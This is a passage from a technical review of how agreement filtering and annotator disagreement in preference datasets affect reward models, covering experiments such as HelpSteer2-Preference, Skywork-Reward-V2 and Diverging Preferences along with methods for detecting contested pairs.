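Wang and colleagues checked their recipe for HelpSteer2-Preference by undoing parts of it. Each time, they trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and scored it on RewardBench, which has 2,985 comparisons in four categories. Chat compares a good response with a bad one, and Chat-Hard compares a great response with a good one. Safety compares refusing an unsafe request with complying, and Reasoning compares correct and incorrect answers in mathematics and code. The overall score is the average of the four.

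| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Widely spread pairs restored | 92.7 | 97.8 | 84.2 | 94.2 | 94.6 |
| Widely spread pairs restored, and all votes used instead of the closest three | 92.3 | 98.6 | 82.2 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Full recipe without 42 prompts that resemble RewardBench prompts | 93.3 | 97.5 | 85.3 | 94.3 | 96.1 |

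Restoring the pairs that the spread rule had removed, about 10% of the collection, lowered the overall score by one point. Nearly all of the loss was in Reasoning (2.1 points) and Chat-Hard (1.5 points). Using every vote lowered the overall score by another 0.4 points. Chat-Hard fell two more points, while Reasoning recovered slightly. Wang and colleagues conclude that a smaller, cleaner dataset trains a better reward model than a larger, noisier one.

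The experiment had no control that removed the same number of pairs at random. This matters less than it usually would, because the filtered dataset gave better results despite being smaller.

The drop in the Reasoning score is odd, since HelpSteer2 excluded prompts with code. The reward model's ability to judge code must come largely from Llama's earlier training, and the noisier labels may have weakened it.

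The restored pairs also had little influence on training. Their three retained votes always conflict, so averaging and rounding them gives zero, which keeps the pair out of training, or "slightly better", except that two votes of 3 against one of −1 (or the mirror image) give "better". Because the loss gives more weight to stronger preferences, the roughly 1,000 restored pairs probably made up less than a tenth of total training weight.

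Those labels may have been bad enough to do damage anyway, since a two–one vote with strong preferences on both sides is a poor guide to which response is better. But part of the difference may be chance. Removing 42 prompts from about 10,000 changed the score by 0.4 points, as much as switching from the closest three votes to all of them. Chat-Hard has only 456 comparisons, so its 1.5-point loss amounts to about seven of them.

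For each version of the data, Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates, saved the model every ten steps, tested up to four saved copies per run, and reported the copy with the highest RewardBench score. This adds to the uncertainty, because picking the best of up to twelve copies on the test itself makes small differences hard to trust. It doesn't favor the filter, since every version got the same treatment.

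The experiment also never restored the 22% of pairs whose votes averaged zero, which are the pairs most likely to be about taste. Restoring them would have had no effect, because this loss multiplies each pair's loss by its preference strength, which is zero for these pairs. The one-point gain therefore supports removing strong disputes but is not evidence for or against removing mild differences of taste.

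A related comparison supports giving strong preferences more weight without removing any pairs. Of two models trained from scratch, the one using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss scored 91.5 overall, and the one using that loss weighted by preference strength scored 92.7. The weighting raised the Chat-Hard score from 80.3 to 83.5 and Safety from 90.5 to 93.2, but lowered Reasoning from 97.9 to 96.0.

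### Dropping the pairs a reward model finds close

Lin and colleagues compared random removal with their filter, which discards the pairs to which a first reward model gives the smallest score gaps. They used roughly 120,000 pairs from Anthropic's data, which has one label per pair. They trained new reward models on subsets containing 40% to 90% of the pairs. Each filtered subset kept the original balance of helpful and harmless pairs and had a random counterpart of the same size.

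They used the reward models to train chatbots and had GPT-4 compare each chatbot's replies with the responses Anthropic's annotators had chosen. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparison pairs without a separate reward model. The table gives the share of comparisons each chatbot won, with the share of data kept in brackets.

| Starting model | Before preference training | All pairs | Best random subset | Best large-gap subset |
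|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 44.1% | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.1% | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 47.1% | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |
| Llama 2 7B, trained with DPO | 53.1% | 66.8% | 62.2% (90%) | 73.6% (60%) |

The large-gap subsets beat the best random ones by 6 to 11 points, which is too much for dataset size to explain. The figures are still noisy. For Mistral, randomly removing 40% of the data seemed to raise the win rate by 4.5 points. Random removal is unlikely to help that much, so the apparent gain roughly shows how much the results can vary because of chance and because the best of several subsets was picked.

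On 1,000 held-out pairs, the filtered reward models picked the annotator's preferred response about as often as the unfiltered model did. Their "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that a model assigns to the annotator's choice, was higher. That number can rise without any improvement in ranking. For example, a model that is right on 70% of pairs has a calibrated accuracy of 59% if all its score gaps are one point, and 65% if they are all two points.

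Wider gaps between rewards could also explain part of the chatbots' improvement, since a larger reward scale has a stronger effect on a chatbot's training. Comparison with a random subset doesn't control for this. Lin and colleagues would have had to rescale the rewards so that every reward model affected its chatbot's training equally strongly.

When GPT-4 judged a sample of the training pairs, it agreed with the human label on 83% of those with the largest gaps but on fewer than half of those with the smallest. The filter therefore tended to keep pairs on which GPT-4 already agreed with Anthropic's annotators. Because GPT-4 also graded the results, some of the improvement may be a closer match to its own preferences.

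Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the discarded pairs contained more than random noise. When they reversed the filter and kept the pairs with the smallest gaps, the resulting reward models were right less than 50% of the time, whereas random labels would have left them near 50%. The first reward model had probably learned the general trend in the data, so pairs whose labels went against that trend ended up with small gaps. Those labels could be mistakes or minority judgments that consistently point in another direction. One label per pair isn't enough to tell which.

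The experiments also included tests of sycophancy, undesirable personas and risky behavior to check for side effects. The filtered reward models generally did slightly better than the unfiltered one, although the results varied considerably with the share of data kept. These tests don't measure whether the model still reflects the preferences of people who were outvoted.

### Dropping pairs whose labels models reject

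The largest experiment is *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which draws on 40 million public comparison pairs. More than 99% of them contain prompts or responses written by language models. Its filter checks whether models agree with the existing labels, so it can reject pairs whose labels everyone would agree with and keep pairs on which people would split evenly.

Annotators first verified a set of pairs by hand, and the developers trained a "gold" reward model on the resulting labels. For most of the data, they kept a pair if its original label matched the gold model's prediction and that of either their best reward model or a group of language models acting as judges. They trained their main reward models on 26 million of the 40 million pairs.

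The gains were much larger than Nvidia's. After eight rounds on an early version of the data, a reward model trained on the original labels averaged 72.2 across six benchmarks, while one trained on the filtered pairs averaged 79.0. Adding rejected pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 83.0. A further 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve the model beyond its starting point.

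Human judgment was essential to this result. When the developers repeated the eight rounds with language models and a reward model but no human guidance, the average reached only 74.2. The form of that judgment mattered as well. They compared three ways for people to check the same kind of data, starting from a model that scored 71.0:

| What the annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
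| Also a list of the qualities a good response should have, with guidance for that pair | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict procedure | 74.2 |

People who chose the response they preferred added 0.4 points to benchmark scores, while people who checked facts and followed written criteria added 3.2. The benchmarks therefore favor verified judgments far more than spontaneous ones. The developers acknowledge that their protocol "may not fully capture minority preferences".

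The filtered data also helped the model predict ordinary human preferences. The PPE Preference benchmark consists of about 16,000 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model predicted 77.3% of these votes correctly, while the best earlier reward models of the usual Bradley-Terry kind, some almost nine times its size, reached 64.2%. This result is evidence against the view that filtering makes reward models worse at predicting real people's preferences.

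One reason is that accuracy on single votes favors predicting the majority choice. On a pair that splits people 70/30, a model can be right at most 70% of the time, which it achieves by always choosing the popular response. A model that predicts a 99/1 split therefore scores just as well as one that correctly predicts 70/30. PPE Preference can show that filtering removed errors, but its score would hardly change if filtering had removed the minority's votes.

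### When only unanimous ratings remain

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report evidence for the opposite conclusion in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They combined the toxicity ratings from the survey of 1,095 Americans and Germans in five ways and used DPO to train seven open models on each version. They compared each model's toxicity before and after training, using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to score every reply from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic).

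The supplement defines the five training sets without giving their sizes, but the survey's figures allow an estimate. The survey collected 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses, and ratings of the same response differed in 85.3% of cases.

| Treatment of disagreement | Approximate number of labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
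| Use the most frequent rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use one rating at random | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only responses with identical ratings | 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity six times as much as requiring full consensus, but it also supplied about twenty times as many labels. The gap in usable pairs may be even wider, because DPO needs two responses, one rated higher than the other. If unanimity on one response is unrelated to unanimity on another, raters were unanimous on both responses in only about 2% of possible pairs. The smaller reduction under full consensus could be due almost entirely to a lack of data.

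Full consensus is also a much stricter rule here than in a typical preference dataset. Every rater had to choose the same point on a five-point scale, whereas Nvidia's recipe only requires the retained votes to agree on which response is better. Nvidia kept about 70% of its pairs, while full consensus kept about 15% of the responses here.

The three middle rows make a better comparison because each uses one label per response. Averaging the ratings worked clearly better than taking the most frequent one. Suppose two people strongly disagree that a response is toxic (a score of 1) and a third agrees that it is (a score of 4). The most frequent rating is 1 and the average is 2, so only the average reflects the third person's rating.

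Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement carries useful information. It might, but averaging also reduces random error, so it would help even if everyone shared the same view and sometimes made mistakes.

The weak result for the most frequent rating may be due to random tie-breaking. With about three raters and five possible answers, many responses have no single most frequent rating, and the researchers broke these ties at random. For example, if half of all people would choose one answer and the rest were spread evenly over the other four, three raters would all choose differently about a third of the time. Taking the most frequent rating therefore often amounts to picking one rating at random, which may be why the two methods performed almost equally.

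Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the removal of near-ties. They trained models on three versions of the toxicity ratings: the full five-point scale, a three-point scale, and a yes-or-no scale that left out every "neutral" answer. Toxicity fell by 0.242, 0.225 and 0.198 respectively. Dropping the neutral answers may have reduced the benefit, but the yes-or-no version also discarded the difference between mild and strong opinions, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

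They also trained models on the ratings of one social group at a time, which gives a rough idea of how much a model could change when a filter removes a group's votes. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic on the same scale than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. Both effects were statistically significant, so differences between groups' ratings do affect the trained models. The gender effect is less than half the 0.084 difference between keeping every rating and using the most frequent one.

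The setting limits how far these results apply to reward models. The survey collected only ratings of single responses to prompts about gender, and DPO doesn't use a separate reward model. The seven models were "uncensored" versions that kept little of the usual safety behavior, so they had unusually large room to improve. The automated scorer agreed with two human experts 85% of the time, in a check of only 50 responses.

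Toxicity is also an indirect measure of what filtering removes. A lower score means GPT-4o mini found the replies less toxic, but it doesn't show that the models reflect the views of more raters. If a minority of raters found blunt language acceptable and the trained model avoided it, the score would improve even though the model didn't reflect their view.

### Tests built from clear winners

Emily Jamison and Iryna Gurevych studied the same problem in text classification in *Noise or additional information?* (2015). Removing training items with low annotator agreement significantly improved results on four of five language tasks. Giving the classifier the level of agreement as a graded label brought no systematic benefit.

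In *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues collected five judgments on each of thousands of English tweets and varied the level of agreement in both the training and test sets. Both choices strongly affected how well offensive-language classifiers appeared to work. The researchers found that low agreement didn't necessarily mean poor annotation and called for more ambiguous cases, especially in test sets.

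RewardBench has few contested pairs. Each comparison marks one response as the winner, and the categories favor differences that most people would agree on, such as a correct solution against an incorrect one. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a reward model has kept information about how people disagree over tone or length.

Filtering out contested pairs can raise the benchmark score even if it removes no errors. Two of the benchmark's four categories depend on correctness or safety, so a filter that tilts the training data towards correctness would improve the score. Nvidia's experiment fits this explanation as well as the one its designers prefer, because restoring contested pairs lowered scores most in the Reasoning category.

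When the winner is less obvious, a reward model's score depends on who picked the winner. Chat-Hard combines six tests, three with human verdicts and three with verdicts from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia compared their best model with a rival that had probably learned from GPT-4's judgments. The two models scored within 2.2 points of each other on the tests with human verdicts, but Nvidia's trailed by 10.8 to 19.2 points on the tests with GPT-4 verdicts.

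The choice of test can reverse the ranking of datasets. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compares reward models of the same kind trained on each of 39 public datasets and on all of them combined. The datasets include two collections of votes by Chatbot Arena users, who chose what they liked without detailed guidelines, and two that Nvidia carefully filtered.

| Training data | RewardBench | PPE Preference (votes by Chatbot Arena users) |
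|---|---|---|
| 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes | 74.5 | 69.4 |
| 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes | 75.0 | 67.1 |
| HelpSteer3 | 87.2 | 65.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | 83.7 | 61.5 |
| All datasets combined | 79.5 | 65.5 |

The model trained on the larger set of Chatbot Arena votes did worse on RewardBench than most of the other models, but it was the best at predicting Chatbot Arena users' choices. A developer who looked only at RewardBench would have discarded the data that best matched those choices. The comparison favors the Chatbot Arena data because its training and test votes come from the same site. It also can't show the effect of filtering alone, since the datasets differ in their prompts, size and judges.

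High RewardBench scores have become a weak guide to performance on newer benchmarks. The Skywork developers tested 31 leading open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, results on seven of them showed no clear trend. Nvidia's one-point gain lies within that score range.

RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, has a Ties category that comes closer to testing contested pairs. Its questions, such as naming a color of the rainbow, have many equally good answers. A reward model does well if it scores the good answers close together and well above the bad ones. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model had the best overall score among thirteen systems, but nine of the other twelve beat it on Ties. Smaller Skywork models did much worse, and the smallest scored 34.0 on Ties, compared with 84.4 on safety.

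We would expect this pattern if filtering widens the score gaps between responses that people consider about equal. But most of the systems that did better on Ties were much larger, and the developers report no separate Ties score for the models they trained on unfiltered data, so model size could also be the cause.

### A test that could detect the loss

A fair test would train on equal amounts of data. For HelpSteer2-Preference, that means comparing the 7,118 pairs left after filtering with 7,118 pairs drawn at random from the original collection of about 10,100. If the filtered set produced a better reward model, the improvement would come from the choice of pairs rather than their number. Ali and colleagues would need the same control, comparing their 260 unanimous responses with about 260 chosen at random.

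The random set would also have to include the near-ties, which a rule that combines several votes into one verdict can't use. The simplest solution is to train on each vote separately. A pair with votes of −1, −1 and 1 would then appear twice in favor of Response 1 and once in favor of Response 2, each time with a third of the usual weight.

The comparison also needs a test set that includes contested pairs and the share of people who prefer each response. On a pair where people split 70/30, ordinary accuracy gives the same score to a model that predicts 93/7 and one that predicts 70/30. Comparing the predictions with the actual vote share would show that the first model is off by 23 percentage points.

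In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) took 25 pairs from each of six preference datasets and asked three annotators to guess how many people out of ten would prefer each response. They report that this gave more reliable estimates than asking the annotators for their own preferences. The annotators also sorted the prompts into 106 with several good answers and 44 with a single correct one.

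A widely used open reward model matched the estimated vote shares well on prompts with one correct answer (correlation 0.80) but only moderately on prompts with several (0.57). Its average error was 16 percentage points on prompts with one correct answer and 26 on those with several.

Padmakumar and colleagues then retrained the model without removing any pairs. They asked a language model, Llama 3 70B, to judge each training pair ten times and turned the results into a margin, *m*, which is 0 for a five–five split, 0.6 for eight–two and 1 for ten–nil. The new loss is

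$$L = -\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}) - m)$$

The margin trains the model to score the two responses further apart on pairs where the ten verdicts agree, while the ordinary loss applies where they split evenly. The method therefore keeps the evenly split pairs, which an agreement filter would delete, but trains for a smaller gap on them.

On prompts with several good answers, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 and the average error fell from 26 to 23 points. On prompts with one correct answer, the correlation hardly changed (0.80 before and after). The correlation improved most, from 0.25 to 0.38, on prompts that had several good answers and came from two datasets the model had not trained on.

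This suggests that a developer can use disagreement without giving up performance on clear cases, but the evidence is limited. The correlation of 0.57 comes from 106 pairs, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.69. The ten verdicts come from asking one language model repeatedly, so they measure that model's uncertainty, not how much a population disagrees. Padmakumar and colleagues also didn't train a version with the contested pairs removed, so their results don't show how filtering would have done on the same test.

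Their test shows an effect that RewardBench would have missed. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model with a similar loss, using margins based on preference strength, and it scored 91.5 on RewardBench, the same as with the ordinary loss. The two experiments used different models, data and margins, so the contrast is only suggestive.

A larger test would need real votes. Lin and colleagues estimate that it can take up to 97 votes to measure a single pair's vote share reliably, but a benchmark needs only the average error over many pairs to be accurate. With ten votes on each of 1,000 contested pairs, the random errors in the vote shares would mostly cancel out. The researchers would also have to choose the final models on separate validation data and equalize the scale of the rewards before training any chatbots on them. If they recorded who cast each vote, they could also see whose preferences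 the filtered model predicts less well.

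## What trained reward models do with contested comparisons

When several people vote on each pair, their votes can also be used to check whether a trained reward model's scores reflect how divided people are. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, then measured how strongly the models favored one response on contested pairs.

For each dataset, the experiment trained two reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, one on the majority label for each pair and the other on every vote as a separate training example. Both kept the contested pairs, so the experiment shows whether keeping them is enough, but not what removing them does.

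### Reward gaps on contested pairs

The researchers tested the models on 500 held-out pairs from MultiPref and 576 from HelpSteer2. For each pair, they converted the gap between the two rewards into a Bradley-Terry probability for the response the model favored, so the lowest possible value is 0.5. The table gives the averages. "High agreement" means that nobody rejected the majority's choice, and "strongly contested" means that people significantly preferred opposite responses.

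| Pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Agreed ties | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Contested | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Strongly contested | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

A well-calibrated model would give much lower figures for contested pairs than for high-agreement ones, since a three–one split among four annotators corresponds to 75% and a two–two split to 50%. On MultiPref, the majority-label model gave 0.798 and 0.786. The groups contain only 178 and 127 pairs, so the difference of 0.012 means little, but the model did not show the large drop expected with good calibration.

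Training on all votes made the model less confident about both contested and high-agreement pairs, but the two figures remained close, at 0.663 and 0.669. That is about right for contested pairs. It is far too low for high-agreement pairs, because it gives only two-to-one odds to responses that almost nobody would vote against.

The result is weaker on HelpSteer2, where both versions were slightly less confident on contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings directly. With combined ratings, the average gap between the two responses' predicted ratings was 0.81 points on high-agreement pairs and 0.71 on contested pairs, but 0.83 on strongly contested pairs.

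All the models gave their smallest reward gaps to pairs that people agreed were ties. The responses in those pairs are probably alike in most ways that matter to people, while those in a contested pair often differ visibly, for example in length. A single reward gap reflects how much two responses differ on whatever usually decides the choice, so a contested pair can look like a clear win.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small reward gap identifies strongly contested pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair ranks as more contested than a randomly chosen other pair. Guessing gives 0.5, and the Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Lin and colleagues proposed a filter that uses a reward model instead of votes and drops the pairs with the smallest gaps. On MultiPref, this filter would therefore probably remove many ties and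 leave most of the contested pairs in place.

### Why all the votes are not enough

Part of the problem is that the same votes can have different explanations. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) distinguishes three things behind the votes on a prompt: the overall direction of preference, persistent disagreement between people, and the share of cases where neither response is really preferred. It works out which combinations of the three fit the same anonymous either-or votes, and proves that repeated votes can identify the persistent disagreement.

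When each person votes once on a pair, an even split looks the same whether people form two firm camps or are all undecided. Repeated votes distinguish the two cases, because people in firm camps will give the same answer every time, while undecided people who pick at random will repeat their first answer only half the time.

Training can also make use of how much annotators agree. *ResponseRank* trains a reward model on comparisons ranked by preference strength, and one version bases strength on how far MultiPref's four annotators agreed on each pair. That version scored 3.0 percentage points higher on RewardBench than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. This suggests that developers can get some of the benefit of filtering without deleting any pairs, although RewardBench has few contested pairs.

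### Reward models that predict a spread

Zhang and colleagues propose giving each response a distribution of rewards with an average μ and a variance σ². The gap between responses A and B then also has a distribution:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the two rewards, which accounts for people's tendency to judge similar responses alike. During training, the researchers set it according to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. A reward gap between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, a gap from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training adjusts the averages and variances until the predicted share of each verdict matches the share among annotators.

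For example, suppose A's average reward is one point higher than B's and ρ is zero. The predicted votes depend heavily on the standard deviation σ of each reward:

| Standard deviation of each reward | A significantly better | A slightly better | Tie | B better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8% | 84% | 8% | 0% |
| 1 | 36% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

An ordinary reward model would have to describe both pairs with the same one-point gap.

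The researchers mark a pair as contested when the gap between the two responses' averages is small relative to their standard deviations. They also tried a classifier that predicts what share of annotators would give a response each of the five helpfulness scores. They treat a response as divisive if the classifier predicts scores at both extremes. The table compares both methods with ordinary models and with an earlier mean-and-variance method from Siththaranjan and colleagues, which ignores ties and preference strength.

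| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| New mean-and-variance method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-score classifier | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

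The best new model on each dataset raised detection AUROC by about 0.16 over the majority-label model, with little or no loss of accuracy. But an AUROC of 0.615 means the model ranks a contested pair above an uncontested one only about 62% of the time, so it can't replace collecting several votes on each pair.

The classifier may have done better on HelpSteer2 because it can represent two groups of people with opposing ratings. A normal distribution has only one peak, so when half of people love a response and half hate it, the distribution can only show their scores as spread widely around the middle. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that human disagreement in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref often forms distinct clusters. Its reward model can learn score distributions with several peaks, and it produced them more often on examples where people disagreed more.

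### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models as judges, asking them which of two responses is better. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge the same groups of pairs and a standard prompt that lets it call a tie. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner about as often for contested pairs (73.8%) as for high-agreement ones (73.1%), and less often for agreed ties (42.6%). On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner less often for contested pairs (57.3%) than for high-agreement ones (64.6%), so the pattern is again clearest on MultiPref.

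The judge also favored compliance over refusal on contested MultiPref pairs with prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. When one response complied and the other refused, the complying response won 68% of the time and lost 18%. When both refused, responses that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time, while those that plainly stated the model couldn't comply lost 71% of the time. On a separate set of ambiguous prompts, answers covering several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, and requests for clarification averaged 6.94.

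They then used the five-score classifier to find the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests graded by a language model. Of the top 50, 21 produced a disagreement over whether to comply and 8 were ambiguous. WildBench's judge preferred the complying response in every disagreement over compliance. Responses that asked for clarification lost in five of six cases.

A chatbot with a consistent policy of refusing or asking for clarification will therefore lose points on questions where many people would support its policy. The same bias could enter training data through filters that use language models to check human labels, such as the one in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. If the language model consistently favors one style of refusal, the filter will tend to keep human labels that agree with it.

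Zhang and colleagues recommend testing general ability only on prompts where people agree, and examining divisive ones separately. They also suggest that developers could remove contested pairs during training or handle them differently. This is another form of agreement filtering, but it identifies the contested pairs explicitly, so a developer could keep them for another purpose.

### Twenty-five raters per item

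Three or four votes give only a rough idea of how divided people are. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 judgments per item. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, people rated 15 responses from 1 to 5 and compared 10 pairs of responses, for a total of 31,250 judgments.

Jiang and colleagues compared average human judgments with the scores of 56 language models, four language-model judges and six reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench. Correlations dropped substantially on items where raters disagreed most or rated the responses about equally good. The researchers had predicted the first result, reasoning that models train mainly on examples with high human agreement. But they didn't vary the training data, so the study can't show that filtering caused the drop.

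Some of the drop is statistical. Correlation falls when the human ratings are closer together, even if the model's errors stay the same size. If the correlation is 0.5 on the full set, it will be about 0.28 on a subset where average ratings have half the standard deviation. Items with similar quality have closer ratings by design. Divisive pairs also have average preferences near zero, because the votes cancel out.

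The study's measure of disagreement adds to the uncertainty. It equals 1 minus the sum of the share of people who chose the more popular response and half the share who called a tie. An even split between the two responses scores 0.5, but so does a pair that all 25 people call a tie. The "high disagreement" pairs may include some where people agreed that the responses were equally good. A reward model that scores the responses in such a pair very differently is making a mistake without overriding anyone's preference.

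The study's title refers to a separate finding, that language models give very similar answers to open-ended questions. The researchers sampled 50 responses per prompt from each of 25 models. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8, while unrelated responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river and less often to a weaver. Annotators have little to disagree about when responses are this similar.

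### Turning preferences into written principles

Measuring reward gaps shows how confident a model is but not which criteria it has learned. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) developed *Inverse Constitutional AI* to explain a preference dataset with a short list of written principles. It has five steps:

1. A language model reads each comparison with its label and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
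2. An algorithm groups similar principles together.
3. The method keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the comparisons, and the method counts how often the result matches the original label.
5. The method discards principles that don't help or that apply to less than 10% of the data, and keeps the best few.

To check the list, another language model labels comparisons using only the principles. The researchers tested this on AlpacaEval, a dataset of 648 comparisons, with every label reversed. A language model matched 34% of the reversed labels without the principles and 61% with them. This shows that the method can find preferences in the data even when they contradict the language model's own.

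Annotators in three datasets showed preferences that have little to do with correctness. When only one response had a numbered list, they chose that response 73% of the time in AlpacaEval, 62% in Chatbot Arena and 72% in PRISM. They preferred responses that "emphasize neutrality over providing information" in 58% of the relevant comparisons in PRISM but 41% in Chatbot Arena.

Findeis and colleagues also used the method to compare two regional groups from PRISM with unusual opinions of particular models. The principles for one group favored concise answers, while those for the other often favored more detail. These lists came from only 30 and 80 comparisons, and the researchers tested them on the same data, so they are plausible explanations, not firm findings. The researchers also warn that a principle can fit people's choices without being the reason for them, and that different lists may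 fit equally well. *Democratic ICAI*, a follow-up, tries to capture more of the reasoning behind people's choices by having simulated personas debate each comparison and collecting their competing explanations.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built on this work in *Feedback Forensics*, a toolkit for measuring which traits a dataset rewards. Users can test ready-made traits, supply their own or generate new ones with *Inverse Constitutional AI*. For each pair, a language model decides which response shows a trait more. The toolkit then measures how well the model's answers agree with people's choices, using Cohen's kappa, and multiplies this by the share of pairs where the trait distinguishes the responses to get the trait's "strength". In the Chatbot Arena data, structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16) had the highest strengths, ahead of factual correctness (0.11). This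 ranking depends on how well the language model recognises factual errors.

In MultiPref, experts and non-experts judged the same pairs, so their preferences can be compared. Verbosity had a strength of 0.30 and 0.32 for two sets of expert votes, 0.37 for both sets of non-expert votes and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. If one response were more verbose in every pair, these figures would mean that experts chose it about 65% of the time and non-experts about 68%. Annotators can therefore share a preference for longer responses on average, even though length was the most common cause of disagreement in the sorted samples of contested pairs.

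### Finding features with sparse autoencoders

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, use a different approach that doesn't start from a language model's guesses about each pair. It has three steps:

1. Convert both responses into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and subtract one from the other. Then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference using only a few features from a larger set. Here it learns 32 features per dataset and uses about four for each pair.
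2. Show a language model five pairs with high values for a feature and ask it to describe what distinguishes the responses. Then check the description on 300 other pairs and discard features whose descriptions don't match.
3. Use logistic regression to estimate how each feature affects the chance that a response wins, while controlling for length.

The first two steps show what a dataset can measure, because annotators can only express a preference about something that differs between the responses. The third step shows what annotators preferred. Filtering the dataset can change both what it can measure and which preferences it records.

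The researchers applied the method to seven datasets. On average, the features predicted annotators' choices with an AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fully trained reward model, so they capture much, but not all, of what a reward model learns. The features matched 60% of the explanations annotators wrote for one dataset, while randomly chosen features matched 33%. The table gives some of the main findings. LMArena is the newer name for Chatbot Arena.

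| Dataset | Feature of a response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't express opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone and avoids partisan language | +9 |
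| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The datasets sometimes contradict each other. Reddit and LMArena users prefer informal responses, while PRISM annotators strongly dislike them. Movva and colleagues warn that combining datasets, which is common, can therefore give a model conflicting signals.

The LMArena result also shows that users can agree on a bad label. The refusal feature mostly picked out pairs in which one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied, and users overwhelmingly chose the less safe response. If several users had judged each of these pairs, an agreement filter would probably have kept most of them. The researchers instead reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the highest values for this feature. Training on the relabeled data raised the reward model's score on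 the safety part of RewardBench 2 from 8.9% to 46.2%, where chance is 25%, and left its other scores about the same.

### Which features divide annotators

Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much the effect of each feature varies between annotators. In the table, β is the average effect and τ is the standard deviation of the effect across annotators. A negative β means most people dislike the feature. The researchers estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose to lists, against the general trend. This estimate and the other figures in the last column depend on the assumption that the effects follow a normal distribution.

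| Feature of a response | β | τ | Annotators with the opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Prose without an outline or formal letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Practical suggestions without ethical or political critique | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |

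The most divisive feature concerns format, consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that response style causes many disagreements. But some other features concern values. The effect of cultural and spiritual reflections varied significantly with political views and education, and the effect of sustainability varied significantly with political views and country. The preference for prose varied with age, gender and education. Removing contested votes on these features could therefore reduce the influence of particular groups, though the published significance tests don't show how large the group differences are.

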